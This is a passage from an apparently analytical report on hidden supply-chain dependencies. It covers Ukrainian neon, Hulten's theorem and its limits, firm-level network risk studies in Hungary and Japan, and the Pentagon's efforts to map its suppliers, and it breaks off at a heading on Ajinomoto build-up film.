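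Neon would probably have failed at least two of the three conditions. According to JRC's figures for the EU code that excludes helium, Ukraine and Russia supplied 42% of imports in 2019–2021, one with 27% and the other with 15%. The concentration index could therefore exceed 0.4 only if a third country supplied about 55%. The EU was also a net exporter of these gases by value, but this is weak evidence about neon because the EU exports a good deal of xenon, which Elsner puts at about a hundred times the price. One litre of exported xenon offsets about a hundred litres of imported neon in the trade balance.

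The screening used the six-digit code 2804.29, which also covers helium. The world produces more than 450 times as much helium as pure neon by volume, so any alert for that code would have been mainly about helium.

A separate code for neon might not have been enough either. In 2017 South Korea got 46.6% of its neon from the United States, 29.7% from Ukraine and 23.6% from China, which gives a concentration index of 0.36, still below the Commission's threshold. Some of the American neon may have originally come from Ukraine, given how much the United States bought there.

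The screening would have been partly right to pass over neon. The EU has four plants that purify the gas, and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, reportedly bought only 20% of its neon from Ukraine and Russia. Europe was more exposed through imported chips, because their makers in Asia and the United States needed neon. Data on neon imports cannot show this indirect dependency, no matter how detailed the product codes are.

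The Commission's economists revised the method in *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU's strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities* (Arjona, Connell García and Herghelegiu, 2023), using a dataset that corrects for re-exports, which can make the EU look more or less dependent on a product than it is. Their list of 204 products was still the latest in September 2025, when a brief from the Council of the European Union (2025) said those products made up about 9.2% of the value of imports from outside the bloc. The correction should help with goods that pass through a country like Moldova, but it cannot separate gases that share a code. The economists Mejean and Rousseaux argue that lists based on trade data need refining with other information, including existing production capacity.

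### Why production figures go missing

The Commission had wanted to use production data in its third condition but used exports instead because the EU's production database had too many missing values at that level of detail. The document does not explain these gaps, though it cites confidentiality as a reason for incomplete data on defence and aerospace.

Statistical agencies generally promise not to reveal an individual company's data. If a country has one producer, publishing national output reveals that company's output. If it has two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn its rival's. Agencies therefore usually withhold a total when fewer than three companies contribute to it, or when one company dominates. In its yearly figures on minerals, the US Geological Survey prints a "W" in place of a withheld number. An agency may also have to hide a second figure so that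 nobody can work out the first by subtraction. If total output is 100 and two of three regions are listed at 60 and 25, the blank third region must be 15.

The markets with the fewest producers are therefore the most likely to have gaps in their published figures. An official can treat a withheld figure as a clue that a market has few producers, but the missing figure does not show whether foreign suppliers could replace them.

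The gaps for neon seem to have had a simpler cause, which was a lack of published data. JRC found no published production statistics for any of the rare gases. Elsner asked German producers, but some did not reply, so the study's figure for national neon output in 2017, 20,000 cubic metres, is only an estimate. Linde was the only company that purified neon in Germany. The study gives risk ratings for helium and xenon but not for neon, for which Elsner judged the few published figures impossible to check.

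### How much neon came from Ukraine?

With no official count, journalists and governments relied on estimates from consultants and companies. These range from 10% to nearly 100%, mostly because they measure different things.

| Ukraine's share | Of what | Year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 70% | Neon supplied to chipmakers | 2014 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| 70–75% | Crude neon | 2015 | Elsner |
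| 30% | South Korea's neon imports | 2017 | Elsner |
| About 50% | All neon | 2022 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| 45–54% | Chip-grade neon, from Ingas and Cryoin alone | 2022 | TechCentral |
| Nearly all | US imports of chip-grade neon | 2022 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| 10% | Crude rare gases of all kinds | 2022 | JRC |

The companies' own numbers are consistent with the figure of about half for chip-grade neon. Ingas made 15,000–20,000 cubic metres a month and Cryoin 10,000–15,000, or about 250–350 tonnes a year combined. The market research firm Techcet put the chip industry's use in 2021 at 540 tonnes. Excluding the quarter of Ingas's output that went to other industries, the two companies' share was 40–56%.

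The world total is much less certain. Elsner's estimate for 2017 is 360 million litres of pure neon, or about 300 tonnes. That is well below what the chip industry alone supposedly used in 2021, and although demand grew in between, it probably did not grow enough to explain the difference. If Elsner's total were right, Ingas and Cryoin would have made at least five-sixths of the world's neon. The best summary is that Ukraine supplied roughly half of chip-grade neon just before the invasion, and that American buyers were far more exposed than South Korean ones.

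### The halt of 2022

Officials knew about the dependency before the invasion. Elsner's study had named the purification plants in Odessa and Mariupol in 2018, and Table.Media's *Semiconductors* (2022) reports that the US government told its chip industry on 11 February 2022 to look for other sources of neon. The invasion began thirteen days later, but qualifying a new source of gas takes 3 to 18 months.

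Cryoin stopped work on 24 February to protect its staff, with orders for 13,000 cubic metres due in March. Ingas was in Mariupol, which Russian forces soon besieged. A third supplier, in Kyiv, said it could not fulfil its contracts. Neon prices in China had already quadrupled between October and late February, and the JRC reports a tenfold rise in March.

A serious shortage looked likely. An industry analyst told Reuters that other companies would need nine months to two years to increase production. Estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranged from one to twelve months' supply. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine Halts Output of Neon Gas, Chip Production at Risk* (2022) reported that chipmakers said they had enough neon for the time being.

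The feared halt in chip production does not seem to have happened. SPIE's 2023 account describes higher costs, more complicated purchasing, and supplies that would remain tight well into that year, but it mentions no chip factory that stopped for lack of neon. This evidence is indirect, and a count of lost chip output would be better, but an optics society writing for the laser industry had good reason to mention a closed factory.

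A simple calculation suggests how chipmakers could have coped. Suppose the industry uses 100 units of neon a month, has 300 in stock and loses 50 units of monthly supply. Its stock would last six months, or twelve if it also cut consumption by a quarter, which is long enough for some new production to start. A company with the same stock and monthly use that bought 90 of its 100 units from Ukraine would run out in a little over three months, or in under five with the same cut. It would need larger stocks or a supplier willing to divert gas from other customers.

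Little evidence covers the years since 2023. *Neon Gas* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, reports that Ukrainian production is largely offline or relocated, with the Ingas plant destroyed and part of Cryoin's operation moved to South Korea. It names China as the largest producer and describes the new supply chain as fragile and untested by a major disruption.

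## Why cheap inputs drop out of economic measures

If neon had had its own customs code, officials would have seen a very small market. DeCarlo and Goodman estimate that American sales of laser gases, the neon-based mixtures used in lithography lasers, were about $40 million a year in 2022. US GDP was then about $25 trillion, more than 600,000 times as much. An official with limited time would start with larger markets, and a well-known result in economics seems to justify that choice.

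### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, to a first approximation, a productivity shock to an industry changes GDP by the size of the shock times the industry's sales divided by GDP:

change in GDP (%) ≈ change in the industry's productivity (%) × (industry's sales ÷ GDP)

If an industry with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 10% less productive, GDP falls by 0.4%. This calculation uses total sales, including sales to other industries, so it already allows for some effects along the supply chain. Economists therefore seemed to have little need to know which industries supplied which.

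Baqaee and Farhi (2019) set out the theorem's assumptions in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* before extending it. Firms compete and take prices as given, every market clears, and the economy is efficient, so no rearrangement of workers and materials would make people better off. Under these conditions, the price of a good equals the value of one more unit to its users, and multiplying the price by the quantity lost gives the damage. The shock must also be small, because the price reflects only the value of that one unit. A chip factory with plenty of neon pays the market price for an extra cylinder, but it would pay far more to avoid running out.

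If half the American supply of laser gas stopped for a year and we treated this as a 50% fall in productivity, the theorem would give a loss of 50% × $40 million, or $20 million, which is 0.00008% of GDP.

Now suppose that no factory can make chips without the gas, and that the factories using it sell $50 billion of chips a year (an invented figure). Without stocks or a substitute, losing half the gas would halve chip output and cut sales by $25 billion. GDP counts only value added, meaning sales minus purchases from other firms. If value added is 60% of sales, GDP falls by $15 billion, 750 times the theorem's estimate. The loss would be larger if other manufacturers could not finish their products for lack of chips, as happened to Japanese carmakers in 2011.

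However, a six-month stock of gas would replace the missing half for the whole year, reducing the loss to zero. The damage could therefore be anything from nothing to $15 billion or more, and the $40 million figure does not narrow that range.

### Why large shocks are different

Baqaee and Farhi illustrate the problem with Walmart and electricity production, each of which has sales equal to roughly 4% of US GDP. Under Hulten's theorem, an equal shock to either would therefore cause the same loss of output. But Walmart's customers can go to other shops, while most users of electricity have nothing to replace it with.

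Their correction tracks how an industry's share of sales changes as the shock grows. When users cannot easily replace a good, its price rises by a larger proportion than its quantity falls. Spending on it then takes up a larger share of GDP, so each further loss does more damage. When substitutes are plentiful, the share shrinks and each further loss does less damage.

The oil crises of the 1970s show how much this matters. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980 world oil production was 13% below its normal growth path. Crude oil was worth 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so the theorem gives a loss of 13% × 1.8%, or 0.23% of world output. By 1979 higher prices had raised oil's share to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, raises the estimated loss to 0.61%. This method works only after the event because it needs oil's share during the crisis.

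Predicting the damage in advance requires an *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, Hulten's theorem remains accurate even for large shocks. At 0, the recipe is fixed, and losing half of one ingredient halves the output. Baqaee and Farhi's simplest model, in which workers cannot move between products, uses a formula that also suits the invented chip industry:

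output = [s × g^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−s)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Here, s is the gas's share of the chips' value (0.08%), g is the fraction of the gas still available, and θ is the elasticity. The results assume no stocks.

| Elasticity | Chip output lost if 10% of the gas stops | Chip output lost if 50% of the gas stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.009% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 27% |
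| 0.01 | 3.3% | 46% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% |

When 10% of an input's supply is lost, an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 is almost indistinguishable from an elasticity of 1, but when 50% is lost, the damage is more than sixty times as great at 0.1 as at 1. Ordinary fluctuations in supply may therefore give little warning of what a large stoppage would do.

The size of the shock can change which industry matters more. In Baqaee and Farhi's simulation of 88 American industries, a small loss of productivity in construction does more damage than an equal loss in oil and gas, because construction is larger, but a very large loss does more damage when it hits oil and gas.

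These results describe whole industries. Baqaee and Farhi point out that firms within an industry mostly make products that can replace one another, so losing a typical firm does less damage than one would expect from its sales. A single point of failure is an exception, and finding one requires information about individual suppliers.

### Ford's suppliers

Before the study, Ford, like many manufacturers, tended to watch suppliers of major assemblies, which made up a large part of its costs. Its risk managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of all its first-tier sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished. Such an analysis needs the probability of each kind of accident, which is hard to estimate for rare events. Simchi-Levi and colleagues instead asked what would happen if a site stopped for any reason.

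The model represents Ford's supply chain as a network of sites and parts. It removes one site at a time, for that site's full time to recover, and finds the response that minimizes Ford's loss, which may mean reallocating stocks, buying elsewhere or idling some plants. The remaining loss, in vehicles, sales or profit, is the site's score. A separate calculation finds each site's time to survive, which for many suppliers was less than a week.

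A simplified version of the calculation shows why the damage from losing a supplier had no correlation with how much Ford spent there:

loss = (time to recover − time to survive) × vehicles per week that need the part × profit per vehicle

The loss from a missing part does not depend on the part's price. If Ford earns $3,000 on a vehicle, to use an invented figure, a missing $2 sensor costs it $3,000, and so does a missing $1,500 set of seats.

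A 2013 MIT News article reported that about 2% of Ford's first-tier suppliers could do very large damage to its profits, and that all of them made cheaper parts. The later paper by Simchi-Levi and colleagues also lists expensive seats and instrument panels among the high-impact parts, so it does not support a general rule that cheap parts are more dangerous. Their data do show that spending is a poor guide to risk. The model identified about 1,500 additional sites that needed attention, and more than 400 that Ford was monitoring even though they posed little risk.

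Cheap parts can also be harder to protect. Ford buys enough seats to press the supplier for a second factory, but it has little leverage over a firm it buys very little from. A few manufacturers dominate the market for some cheap, high-volume parts, which makes a second supplier hard to find. MIT News gives the example of a European plant whose shutdown in 2012 caused a shortage of a polymer used in fuel tanks, brake parts and seat fabrics. The plant took six months to restart.

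The model probably understates some losses because it assumes that Ford always finds the best response. Ford could work from its own parts lists and stock records, but a government that wanted to model a whole economy this way would first have to find out who supplies whom.

### Hungary's tax records

In some countries, firms report the value-added tax (VAT) on their sales to each business customer, so the records show who sold to whom and for how much. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2022) uses anonymised Hungarian VAT records to reconstruct the links between 91,595 firms in 2017. It then calculates each firm's economic systemic risk index, which is the share of the whole network's output that would be lost if the firm stopped and nobody replaced its supplies or its purchases.

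The calculation has four steps:

1. The researchers assign each firm one product, based on its industry code, and a recipe. For firms that make physical things, goods are essential inputs and services are not. A tyre maker with half its rubber can make only half its tyres, but it can keep making most of them without its consultants.
2. They stop one firm completely.
3. They reduce the output of its customers, then of those customers' customers, and so on. They do the same for its suppliers, who have lost a buyer. If the stopped firm had a small market share, its customers lose less, because the researchers assume that small suppliers are easier to replace.
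4. When the changes become smaller than 1%, they add up the lost output, weighting each firm by its sales.

A firm's index is the sum, over every firm i in the network, of i's share of total sales multiplied by the fraction of its output that i loses.

The index was below 1% for 99.8% of firms. But 32 firms each had an index of about 23%, meaning that the loss of any one of them would affect nearly a quarter of the country's production. Diem and colleagues report in the 2021 preprint of the study that these 32 firms account for 45% of the total risk, and the top 100 for 74%.

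The totals exaggerate the number of separate dangers. About two-thirds of the 32 firms depend on one another so heavily that if one stops, they all do, and the rest supply that group. The failure of any of the 32 would therefore cause much the same collapse, so adding up their scores counts the same damage many times.

Size is a good guide to risk for most Hungarian firms, explaining 90% of the variation in the risk index on a logarithmic scale. It is a poor guide to the 32 riskiest, which include both very large firms and firms thousands of times smaller. An official who looked only at large firms would miss the small ones, which are dangerous only because of whom they supply. Their customers could remove much of the risk by adding another supplier. A list of the riskiest firms would also go out of date quickly, since 12 of the 32 in 2016 had been replaced by 12 others by 2017.

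Diem and colleagues say their findings strongly disagree with Hulten's theorem. The conflict is smaller than that suggests, because the theorem approximates the effects of small shocks, while the index measures the complete loss of a firm. The index also comes from a simulation, and the preprint shows how much the result depends on the recipes.

| Assumed recipe | Firms in the riskiest group | Output affected if one stops |
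| --- | --- | --- |
| No input is essential | no distinct group | much lower |
| Goods are essential to physical producers, services are not | 32 | about 23% |
| Every input is essential to physical producers | 47 | about 23% |
| Every input is essential to every firm | 66 | about 42% |

The simulation does not track calendar time, so it cannot compare time to survive with time to recover. It also leaves out imports, so it would not show a Hungarian factory's dependence on a foreign gas or resin. This is a serious gap for a small, open economy.

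### What industry averages hide

Few governments have records like Hungary's, and most economic models rely on input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. The tables economists commonly use divide the economy into between 56 and about 400 industries. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what goes wrong. The industry names in the version here are invented.

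Component makers supply two assembly firms. One sells only to carmakers and the other only to makers of hospital equipment. A component maker that produces a quarter of its industry's output fails. The table below compares the losses estimated from an input-output table with those estimated by tracing the actual links between firms.

| Method | Carmakers' loss | Equipment makers' loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
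| Input-output table, whichever component maker fails | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Actual links, if it supplied the carmakers' assembler | 25% | 0% |
| Actual links, if it supplied the equipment makers' assembler | 0% | 33% |

The input-output table is wrong in both cases because it treats the two assemblers as one average firm. Real firms in the same industry can differ just as much. Across Hungarian industries, two firms with the same industry code made, on average, only 19.3% of their purchases from the same industries and 23.5% of their sales to the same industries.

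To measure the error for a whole economy, the researchers used 2019 data on 243,399 Hungarian firms and 1.1 million supply links. They used monthly employment data to estimate how hard the first months of Covid-19 hit each firm, and generated 1,000 artificial shocks that were identical at industry level but hit different firms. They ran every shock through both the firm-level network and an industry-level version. The industry-level version underestimated the total loss by up to 37%. Both loss estimates come from models, so the 37% measures the effect of averaging, not the gap between an estimate and Hungary's actual loss.

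Economy-wide statistics can hide individual firms, and for a single point of failure this matters more than the error in the total. If one plant suddenly stops, the statistics may show only a small dip in its industry's output, without showing which customers will run short.

### Finer data from Japan and Europe

Even firm-level records can mislead, because many firms have several factories. *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products* (Inoue and Todo, 2024) maps 183,951 Japanese manufacturing sites, which belonged to 157,537 firms and made 2,396 kinds of product. Because the census lists what each site makes but not whom it trades with, Inoue and Todo had to infer the links. They assumed that an input belonged in a product's recipe if more than half of the sites making that product seemed to have access to it. This rule excludes, for example,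 the food a car factory buys for its canteen. They then chose the smallest set of supplying sites that could provide each recipe.

In the simulation, one randomly chosen site stops, and the stoppage can spread to its customers, though this is less likely if a customer has other working suppliers of the same product. After 100,000 runs for each setting, Inoue and Todo found that stoppages spread further between sites than between firms, and further when they used detailed products instead of broad industry codes. Under broad codes, two suppliers in the same industry look interchangeable even if they make different things. When the researchers treated all sites as making the same product, stoppages hardly spread.

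In the firm-level data, stoppages that began in Tokyo spread further than those that began elsewhere, which might lead a government to concentrate protection there. The difference disappeared in the site-level data. Many companies have their headquarters in Tokyo and their factories somewhere else, which also affected the estimates of damage from the 2011 earthquake.

Inoue and Todo could not check their inferred links against real ones. They also chose the smallest possible set of suppliers, which leaves out backups that factories may have and probably makes stoppages spread too easily in the simulation.

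The European Central Bank has tried to improve the industry tables. Attinasi, Boeckelmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling the hidden costs of critical dependencies* that a standard table groups cobalt with marble and sandstone under mining and quarrying. They separated out the products for which a country depends on a few foreign suppliers, then modelled a sudden halt in supply from the opposing geopolitical bloc. The euro area and the United States lost supplies from a bloc led by China, and China lost supplies from the West.

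| Economy | Loss of final demand, 1995 | Loss of final demand, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euro area | 0.04% | 0.41% |
| United States | 0.08% | 0.32% |
| China | 2.1% | 1.4% |

The affected products made up 0.01% of the inputs that American producers buy and 0.07% of those that Chinese producers buy. The loss was around 20 times as large as the share of inputs that stopped. This is far below the factor of 750 in the laser-gas example, partly because users in the ECB's model can replace some of the inputs they lose.

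Attinasi and colleagues consider their estimates too low. The model leaves out temporary factory stoppages, the main danger from a single point of failure, and may understate how hard it is to replace very specialised inputs. Their list of products also comes from customs data with the same six-digit codes that hid neon.

### How little anyone knows about substitutes

All these models depend on an estimate of how easily users can replace a lost input, and almost nobody has measured this for individual materials. Baqaee and Farhi used just three elasticities for the whole American economy because more detailed estimates were not available. The Hungarian study uses industry codes to identify the inputs a firm cannot do without. Inoue and Todo's model allows customers to switch to another supplier of the same product but never to a different product.

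Setting the elasticity of substitution too high makes a dangerous input look safe, while assuming a fixed recipe can make an ordinary input look dangerous. For example, laser makers cut their neon use after the 2015 price rise, which a model with a fixed recipe would have ruled out.

Substitution also gets easier with time. A factory that cannot change its gas mixture this week may manage it in a year, after tests. An elasticity of substitution estimated from annual data may therefore be far too high for the first month of a stoppage, when stocks are running down and testing of a replacement has barely begun.

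Diem and colleagues suggest surveying many firms about how badly the lack of each specific input would affect them. The research they cite on which inputs are essential covers 56 broad industries, and these categories are much too coarse to single out one gas.

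## Why suppliers do not disclose their own suppliers: the Pentagon's mapping efforts

A government that wants better data than industry tables provide can ask firms whom they buy from. DoD should be unusually good at this, because it is a huge customer and Congress has repeatedly told it to identify its suppliers. More than 200,000 of them help make its weapons and other goods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed DoD's attempts to identify them. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) shows that the department knew little about suppliers below the first few tiers.

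GAO was examining dependence on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, not single points of failure. The two searches need much of the same information, starting with who makes each part. But a search for foreign suppliers would miss a part whose only source is a single plant in Ohio.

### What the origin field records

DoD records its contracts in the Federal Procurement Data System, the main database of federal purchases. For fiscal years 2020 to 2024, the database lists 115 active contracts related to the F-35 fighter jet, 114 of them with the United States as the country of origin. Yet Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor (the company that holds the main government contract), found Chinese magnets in some of the aircraft.

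The database entries are probably correct. The origin field lists only the country that most of the product's content comes from, and any product that counts as American under the Buy American Act is automatically listed as "United States". A product manufactured in the United States generally counts if more than 65% of the cost of its components is American, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. An off-the-shelf commercial product made there counts wherever its components come from. An aircraft with $50 million of components could have almost $17.5 million of foreign ones and still be listed as American, so a few foreign magnets would not change its entry.

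A second field shows whether the finished product comes from an American factory. Both fields exist to check compliance with buying laws, and neither covers subcontractors. By value, about 96% of the goods DoD bought over those five years are recorded as American. For microcircuits bought as separate items, worth $1.3 billion, the figure is nearly 100%. Some of those were American, since one DoD office bought more than $400 million of special circuits from trusted domestic suppliers. But DoD estimates that 88% of all microelectronics production is overseas, and the database cannot show where the chips inside DoD's other purchases came from.

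### Below the prime contractor

DoD counts tiers from the prime contractor, not from itself.

In 2020 DoD began building a tool, SCREEn (Supply Chain Risk Evaluation Environment), to trace the F-35's electronics and propulsion suppliers, and later extended it to about 40,000 parts. By April 2025 it listed the country of origin of first- and second-tier suppliers for 30,000 of them. But officials estimated they had this information for less than 10% of the firms that supply components and raw materials for those parts. DoD had used SCREEn to compare alternative suppliers, but had not yet used it to find a foreign dependency and deal with it in advance.

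The Defense Industrial Base Modeling and Analysis Project (DIBMAP) covered more weapons in less depth. In February 2023 the deputy secretary of defense ordered staff to collect supplier data for 110 weapon programmes, and the project eventually covered 732 weapon systems and programmes. The instructions ruled out extra costs and changes to contracts, so staff could use only what DoD offices already had or could get by asking. They generally covered two tiers. Officials said the data had generally revealed no foreign dependencies they did not already know about. DIBMAP showed the suppliers of the MQ-9 Reaper drone as mainly American, with some in Europe, but a separate, deeper study found Chinese involvement in the lower tiers. By March 2025 DoD had paused the project.

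Figures for Honda's American company suggest how much a two-tier map leaves out. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, reports that researchers found 245 first-tier suppliers, 1,643 in the second tier, 4,605 in the third and 4,330 in the fourth. The first two tiers contained about 17% of these suppliers. Weapons supply chains may be shaped differently, but DIBMAP could have met its goal and still missed most of the firms involved.

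The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts, clothing and other supplies for the armed forces, hired a company to survey 63 suppliers. By the time of GAO's review, 37 had agreed to take part, 22 had refused or not replied, and four were still deciding. Only five had given complete answers. Agency officials told GAO that participation was too low for the analysis to have any value, and that getting more information would require contract clauses.

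### Buying a map instead

Several companies sell software that maps supply chains without suppliers' cooperation, using sources such as stock-market filings, shipping records and press releases. In 2024 the Air Force assessed three of these tools and found their maps 60 to 70% accurate. The tools reported risks that did not exist and missed some suppliers.

GAO does not explain how the Air Force measured accuracy, but a rough calculation shows why such a figure is too low for finding single points of failure. Suppose a tool has a 65% chance of finding each real supply link. To reveal that the pencil factory's paint and eraser suppliers share a pigment plant, it must find both suppliers' links to the plant. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding both is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, so the tool would miss the shared plant more often than not.

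False alarms would also use up a lot of staff time. If 20 of 1,000 suppliers are dangerous and a tool classifies each supplier correctly 65% of the time, it will flag 13 of the dangerous ones and 343 of the harmless ones. About one alarm in 27 is real, so an office that can investigate 50 of them should expect to find about two dangerous suppliers.

The tools can still provide leads to check. One weapon programme received an alert about new leadership at a company, with suspected ties to a foreign supplier, and used it to plan a response. But an official in another programme found so many unverified links that the information was unreliable.

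### Why suppliers keep quiet

Suppliers that turned down the Defense Logistics Agency's survey said that no contract required them to answer, that they had few resources for the extra work, and that they did not want to share proprietary information.

Suppliers have a commercial reason to keep their own suppliers secret. A prime contractor that learned where its supplier buys a part could buy directly from the source or demand a lower price. Toyota addressed this concern by promising not to use its supplier database in price negotiations. One DoD official suggested that suppliers could report directly to the department, so that the prime contractor would never see the data.

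DoD also has less power over small suppliers than its budget suggests. A chip company with thousands of civilian customers can ignore a military questionnaire. Hudgins (2025), in *Supply Chain Risk Management for Army Air to Ground Missile Acquisition Programs*, studied a sample of companies that help make the Hellfire missile and its successor. The prime contractors got more than 60% of their revenue from DoD, while the specialised firms in the lowest tiers depended on it very little. Those firms were also the hardest to replace and the most likely to disrupt missile production. The finding rests partly on judgement, because data on the lower tiers were scarce, but it fits Ford's experience of having little leverage over firms from which it buys little.

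A company that discovers a problem may lose money by reporting it. US law bans certain magnets from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in military equipment. When Lockheed Martin told DoD that the F-35 contained Chinese magnets, DoD paused manufacturing for several months to find other suppliers. One official described six-month stoppages to GAO, in 2023 and 2024, during which DoD stopped paying the contractor. GAO's main text dates the disclosures to those two years, but a footnote says 2022. DoD decided that the magnets posed no safety risk and issued two waivers so it could accept the aircraft. GAO concludes that DoD might not have known about the magnets if Lockheed Martin had not reported them.

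The magnet maker does not seem to have been a single point of failure. Production paused because the magnets were illegal, not because anyone had stopped making them, and DoD found alternatives within months. But the episode gave other suppliers a reason not to examine their own purchases too closely.

DoD staff discovered another Chinese connection on a visit to Lockheed Martin. Robotic arms on the F-35 assembly line came from a German manufacturer that now had a Chinese owner. Even a complete list of the aircraft's parts would not have included them, just as a list of a chip's materials would omit the neon in the laser used to make it.

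### Ammunition, whose designs the Army owns

The Army knows far more about who supplies its ammunition. It has had a model of the industry since 2004, and used it to identify several Chinese sources in the supply chain for 155 mm artillery shells. Army officials explained to GAO that DoD designs the ammunition and owns the rights to the data. The Army therefore does not have to ask a contractor what goes into a shell, and can presumably give the same drawings to a second manufacturer.

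Ownership of the designs is probably only part of the explanation. A shell is much simpler than a fighter with 40,000 parts, and the Army started its model sixteen years before DoD began SCREEn. A design may also specify a chemical without naming every company that makes it, so the Army still had to combine government and commercial data to find the Chinese sources.

To extend this advantage to other weapons, DoD would need technical data from the companies that designed them. In 2025, Congress considered a similar proposal to make contractors disclose the data that military staff need for repairs. The final law instead requires DoD to build a digital inventory of technical data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The inventory may show DoD which data it lacks, but does not oblige contractors to provide them.

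### Should contracts require disclosure?

Regulators in some other sectors and countries impose reporting duties, but DoD had not made reporting countries of origin a general requirement in its prime contracts by the time of GAO's review. Officials who favour such a requirement argue that it would add little to the price of a contract because the information already exists. Manufacturers use planning software to track stock and reorder parts, and private companies have required their suppliers to share data from it.

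Other officials and industry representatives expect costs to rise significantly if prime contractors have to trace every supplier. They say the data are especially difficult and expensive to get once a contract is in force. They would limit any requirement to critical components or to weapons at an early stage of purchase.

The two sides are closer than they seem. The Defense Business Board, a panel that advises DoD on management, recommended mandatory clauses in January 2025, but wanted to start with new contracts and high-risk items. The main disagreement is about cost. DoD could settle it by trying the clauses on a few programmes and comparing prices, as GAO recommended.

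A contract clause requiring disclosure could still fail for reasons other than cost. A firm's planning software lists only its direct suppliers, so each tier has to pass the request down to the next. The request may stop at the first firm that can refuse without serious consequences. Officials and industry representatives also told GAO that some suppliers might hide foreign dependencies even if contracts required them to be reported.

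A disclosure duty limited to high-risk items would miss materials that officials have not thought to worry about. For example, *The Pentagon Doesn't Need to Reinvent Supply Chain Transparency* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a provision in the defence law for fiscal year 2023 that requires contractors to disclose where rare-earth magnets come from. A contractor that cannot do so gets 180 days after delivery to set up a tracking system. A similar list of high-risk items drawn up in 2010 would probably not have included packaging resin. A limited duty is still a sensible way to learn what disclosure costs.

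### What has changed since the review

GAO recommended that DoD plan and fund the sharing of supply-chain data, put one organisation in charge of adopting commercial practices, and study disclosure requirements, for example by testing them. DoD accepted all three recommendations. In January 2026 it gave the work to a new coordinating group and promised to finish by June. The group was also to recommend what data vendors should have to submit. GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026, although its progress notes dated from January.

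Congress acted sooner on the penalty for honest reporting. The defence law for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, created a temporary waiver for contractors that find a banned item in their supply chain and promptly report it. Deliveries and payments can then continue, according to the law firm Pillsbury, provided the programme manager finds no security, safety or flight risk. Taft's *FY26 NDAA*, a summary from another law firm, adds that the contractor must plan how to comply in future and show that it did not knowingly break the rules. The power to grant these waivers expires on 1 January 2028.

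How much this changes a contractor's incentives depends on the cost of searching. Suppose, using invented figures, that a contractor has a 5% chance of having a banned part somewhere in its supply chain. Replacing the part would cost $5 million, and a stoppage would cost $60 million. If the contractor does not look, someone else has a 10% chance of finding the part, and the contractor would then pay both costs. The table leaves out the cost of the search.

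| Rule | Expected cost if the contractor looks and reports | Expected cost if it does not look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No waiver | $3.25 million | $325,000 |
| Waiver for prompt disclosure | $250,000 | $325,000 |

Without a waiver, looking costs ten times as much as not looking. The waiver cuts the cost of looking by $75,000, which might pay for checking a few suspicious parts but hardly for tracing thousands. A contractor would still search thoroughly only if the law required it or DoD paid for it. The waiver also covers only breaches of the sourcing rules. Depending on one American plant breaks no rule, so the waiver gives a supplier no reason to report it.

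The same law requires DoD to open a public registry by 1 January 2027 where vendors can voluntarily declare that their products meet sourcing rules. False declarations may bring liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. According to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026), DoD must also brief Congress by May 2027 on whether the registry could become a common place for contractors to document their supply chains. Companies with compliant, well-understood supply chains are the most likely to register, so the registry may be least informative about the riskiest suppliers.

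DoD may also get some of the data without questionnaires. *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the deputy secretary has ordered software to automate access to contractors' financial systems. The software is meant to show costs rather than suppliers, but companies often use the same planning software for finance and purchasing. If DoD can automate access to financial records, it may be able to do the same for purchasing records, at least for firms that deal with it directly.

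Meanwhile, the government has been trying to reduce the burden on contractors. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July 2026 DoD suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification rules and began a review aimed at lowering barriers to compliance. According to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*, lawyers and industry groups warned that a proposal to make 38,000 contractors disclose foreign ownership could delay purchases, and that its exemption for commercial contractors was unclear.

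Caldwell calls the supply-chain tracking initiatives an "overlapping mess of reports and requirements" and recommends borrowing methods from existing schemes, such as those that trace responsibly mined minerals. DoD could then avoid inventing its own system, and suppliers that already take part would have less new work. But such schemes cover only materials that someone has already chosen to trace, which is also the main limitation of a list of high-risk items.

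The tracing policy that President Trump ordered in July 2026 is more ambitious, but it may conflict with the 2026 defence law. According to Wiley's newsletter, the law requires DoD to list the special defence clauses that may apply to commercial products, and bars it from making contractors pass any other such clauses down to commercial subcontractors. These subcontractors are often the lower-tier firms that DoD knows least about. How far the tracing policy reaches will depend partly on whether DoD includes a tracing clause in that list.

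## How a surge in demand turns a known supplier into a bottleneck: Ajinomoto build-up film

Makers of powerful processors faced a shortage in 2020 because orders grew faster than factories could expand. Even a complete list of suppliers would not have revealed the problem, since chip companies knew who made their packages and most of the factories involved were working normally. A *bottleneck* is the stage that limits the output of a whole production line, and a stage can become one because demand rises, even if nothing breaks.

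### The film and the substrate

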